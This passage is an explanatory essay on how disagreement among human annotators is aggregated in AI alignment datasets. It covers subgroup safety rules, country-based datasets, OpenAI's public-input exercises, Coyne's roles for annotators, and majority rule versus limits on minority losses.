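Most groups had their own rules, which identified responses the overall majority considered safe. A model trained on majority labels would not learn that these groups objected. The rules explained less of the disagreement for women, white people, people with degrees and Generation Z. These were the largest groups in their categories, so the overall majority already resembled them.

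Comparisons between groups suggest what the rules contain. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded warmly before changing the subject to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. In another, a chatbot recommended tea for a cough. College-educated annotators objected, possibly because they saw this as medical advice, but those with less education did not.

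Annotators sometimes disagree for reasons other than their values. Oesterling and colleagues found that some had misunderstood the instructions and marked safe responses as unsafe because the user had written something harmful, even though the task was to judge only the chatbot. Others thought changing the subject was an inadequate response to a harmful remark, a question the instructions didn't settle. Any random group of annotators would also differ from the rest on some conversations, and smaller groups have noisier majorities, so a group's level of disagreement should be compared with that of random groups.

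The researchers suggest adding each underrepresented group's rules to the majority's, so that a response counts as unsafe if any group objects to it. This protects groups that want more caution but not groups that want less, because the method allows features only to make a response less safe and so can't describe a group that accepts what the majority rejects. The combined rules could also flag many more responses. If eight groups each objected to a different 3% of responses, the rules would flag another 24%.

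### Countries as pools

Two recent datasets try to represent more countries, and they treat conflicts between annotators differently. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. The dataset contains every individual judgement and no combined label, so its users choose the aggregation rule.

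The paper's main finding is that a varied pool of annotators isn't enough if the responses they choose from are all alike. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries, with samples that matched each national population on characteristics such as age and education. Participants chose among responses that expressed different values, and their choices varied widely within every country. The 21 language models that answered the same prompts in English varied much less. Nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of participants.

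Preference datasets usually ask people to choose among responses from such models. A religious annotator might want a grieving user to hear about faith, but if all the responses are secular, the annotator can only vote for a secular one. Only 15% of sets of four ordinary responses included one that expressed traditional values. Asking a single model to write four responses that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. Annotators can therefore vote unanimously even when they disagree in ways the responses gave them no opportunity to express.

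Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, used existing survey answers instead of collecting new judgements. They took 100 people from each of 20 countries in the Integrated Values Survey, which uses nationally representative samples. Language models turned each person's answers into everyday dilemmas, each with one response that fits the person's stated values and one that conflicts with them, producing about 500,000 synthetic comparisons. The researchers then trained a separate model for each of five countries, so Japanese and Brazilian preferences were never combined in one model.

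Separate models reduce the number of people who are outvoted, but some still are. In the example of the company with 100 annotators in one country and 50 in another, a single label overrides 70 of the 150. Separate labels for each country override 40, because 30 people in the first country and 10 in the second disagree with their country's majority. Agarwal and colleagues asked 176 evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan to choose the response more typical of values commonly held in their country, rather than the one they personally preferred. The evaluators judged the PLURAL models' responses more representative than the comparison models'. This is a good test of whether a model reflects national tendencies, but it gives people whose values are in the minority in their country no way to report that the model serves them badly.

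### OpenAI's public-input exercises

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared public preferences with the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of up to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. A language model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and on average participants agreed with its ranking about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

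The average does not show who disagreed. Agreement of 80% could mean that every participant objected to a fifth of the rankings, or that a fifth of the participants objected to all of them.

OpenAI resolved conflicts by first looking for preferences that participants shared and then reviewing the resulting proposals internally. Reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or practicality. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the proposals OpenAI did not adopt included tailored political content and erotica for adults. OpenAI explained that participants judged individual conversations and didn't consider wider risks, such as large-scale political manipulation. It left disagreement among participants to future research.

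A follow-up using the same study addresses that disagreement more directly. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, released the reasons that participants had given for their preferences, in the form of criteria for a good response. Participants rated criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. The full version keeps about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, including ones that contradict each other. To score a response, the researchers add up the weights of the criteria it meets:

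weight = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

The fourth root keeps popular criteria from dominating the rest. A criterion that 16 people rated 6 on average has a weight of 12, while one that a single participant wrote and rated 10 has a weight of 10.

The core version is closer to a majority label. For each prompt, it keeps up to four of the highest-rated criteria that are compatible with one another. One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the model to leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while others wanted it to include the Islamic context. The core version contains neither criterion. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives among the participants.

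They also found that the two versions predicted the crowd's average ranking of new responses about equally well. The full version put 75% of pairs in the right order, and the core version 76%. This is weak evidence that the core version preserves what matters, because the average ranking is itself a combined judgement. A criterion that only a few people care about could be missing from the core version without lowering its score.

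### Three roles for an annotator

Whether losing a dissenting vote is a problem depends on the annotator's role. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. In the first, extension, annotators apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. In the second, evidence, they help establish something the designers don't know, either a fact or what a community believes. In the third, authority, they represent the public and have a right to help decide how the model behaves.

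| Role | What a dissenting vote means | Rule that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | The annotator has probably misjudged what the designers want | Majority label, which the designers may overrule |
| Evidence about a fact | The annotator is probably mistaken, but may have noticed something | Majority label |
| Evidence about a community's views | The community is divided | Shares of the vote |
| Authority | A person with a right to be heard disagrees | Whichever rule is fair, with majority rule as the usual starting point |

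InstructGPT is Coyne's main example of extension, because OpenAI stated that it was aligning the model to its researchers' preferences. Anthropic's early RLHF work comes closer to evidence, since annotators decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Gordon and colleagues' simulated juries are an example of authority, because their designers choose which people should determine the result instead of asking which people are most likely to be right.

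Coyne argues that annotators have authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public, and that the company probably also has to agree to be bound by their decision. By this standard, the participants in OpenAI's exercise provided evidence but had no authority, because the company remained free to reject what they wanted.

Mixing the roles can defeat the purpose of collecting judgements. If a company wants to know what a community finds offensive, but removes annotators who disagree with its researchers, it learns mostly what its researchers find offensive. Vague instructions cause a similar problem, because some annotators will apply company policy, others their own values and others what they think most people believe. Coyne also warns that a company might describe its annotators as independent while keeping control of the result, and so appear to share responsibility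 for harm for which it alone is responsible.

Coyne's remedy is to collect different kinds of judgement separately. Whether a medication dose is correct is a question of fact, so annotators need relevant expertise and should provide evidence. Whether a word is offensive depends on what the community thinks. A model's tone is largely for the company to decide. Whether a model should take sides on a political controversy should be decided by people with the authority to do so, because the answer affects the public and reasonable people disagree about it.

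This makes it much clearer when majority voting is appropriate, but it leaves two problems. First, a developer who learns that 60% of a community finds a joke offensive still has to decide whether the model should tell it. Second, if one group of annotators provides evidence about harm while another extends the company's views on helpfulness, someone has to decide how much each should count. For the second problem, Coyne proposes asking again whether designers, evidence or the public should settle the conflict between the two values.

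### Majority rule on shared norms

The case for majority rule is strongest when everyone has to live with the same decision. One example is whether a model should write political messages tailored to individual voters. Personal settings can't resolve this, because people who object will still receive the messages that others send. A majority vote gives each person equal weight and, as in May's theorem, treats both answers the same. If permission required 80% support, a minority of 21% could impose its view on the rest.

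Coyne describes majority rule as the default way to settle disagreements and reports a common view that even the losers have reason to accept the result, particularly when many issues are put to a vote and they can expect to win some of them. If a population splits 60–40 on each of 100 norms, and the splits are unrelated, only about 2% of people will be outvoted on more than half of the norms.

But if the same 40% are outvoted every time, they have little reason to accept the next result as part of a fair exchange. Coyne notes that some philosophers are sceptical of majority rule, citing Arash Abizadeh, whose 2021 article is about persistent minorities.

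A defender of majority rule can reply that developers should check for annotators who are regularly outvoted, not abandon voting. Developers can check this if they keep individual judgements and know which ones came from the same person. In Community Alignment, the median annotator made 67 comparisons, enough to show whether someone usually loses. Developers can't find these annotators in a dataset of majority labels alone, even if every vote was fair.

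### Taste and harm

On matters of taste, a personalised model can often give each group what it wants, so nobody has to be outvoted. The usual reply is that a model needs a default when it knows nothing about the user. Coyne goes further and argues that companies have no moral duty to consult others about style, because the model is their product. A default does little damage when users can easily change it, so this reply is fairly convincing for length and tone. It is weaker for users who don't know they can ask for something else, or who have to ask again in every conversation.

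Votes are a poorer guide when the decision could seriously harm a minority, because they don't record how much is at stake for each person. Dai and Fleisig give the example of a person who prefers longer text and text without gendered stereotypes, but cares much more about avoiding the stereotypes. The people who object most strongly to a stereotype may also be a small share of the annotators.

One way to protect them without giving up on the general good is to limit how much anyone can lose. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show how to find the model with the highest total welfare among those that respect such a limit. They measure each person's welfare against a model that picks between two responses at random:

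welfare = (value of A − value of B) × (chance that the model picks A − ½)

Suppose 80% of people value response A 2 units more than B, while the other 20% value B 6 units more than A. Always choosing A gives the highest average value. If neither group may end up more than 1 unit worse off than if the model chose A and B equally often, the model can choose A at most two thirds of the time.

| Chance that the model picks A | Welfare of the 80% | Welfare of the 20% | Average |
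|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | −3 | 0.2 |
| 67% | 0.33 | −1 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The limit cuts both the minority's loss and the average gain by two thirds. With many kinds of question, the reduction in average gain can be smaller, because the model can follow the minority on questions where the minority cares a lot and the majority cares little. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the problem stays mathematically simple here too, as long as each person's values are a weighted sum of fixed features. They illustrate the method with people's preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems. The method needs a separate estimate of each person's or group's values on a common scale, so comparing stakes is still difficult.

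Defenders of majority rule also object that "harm to a minority" can describe almost any defeat. People who enjoy cruel jokes are a minority too, and they lose something if a model won't write such jokes. Refusing can also cause serious harm. If a group that objects to drug use could block all answers on the subject, drug users would lose safety information that might keep them alive. A limit on losses handles this better than a rule that lets any group veto a response, because it counts the losses from both refusing and answering.

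Someone still has to decide which losses count and how large they may be. If a simple majority decided this, it could remove the protection whenever it found it inconvenient. Many constitutions address the same problem by requiring more than a simple majority to change basic rights.
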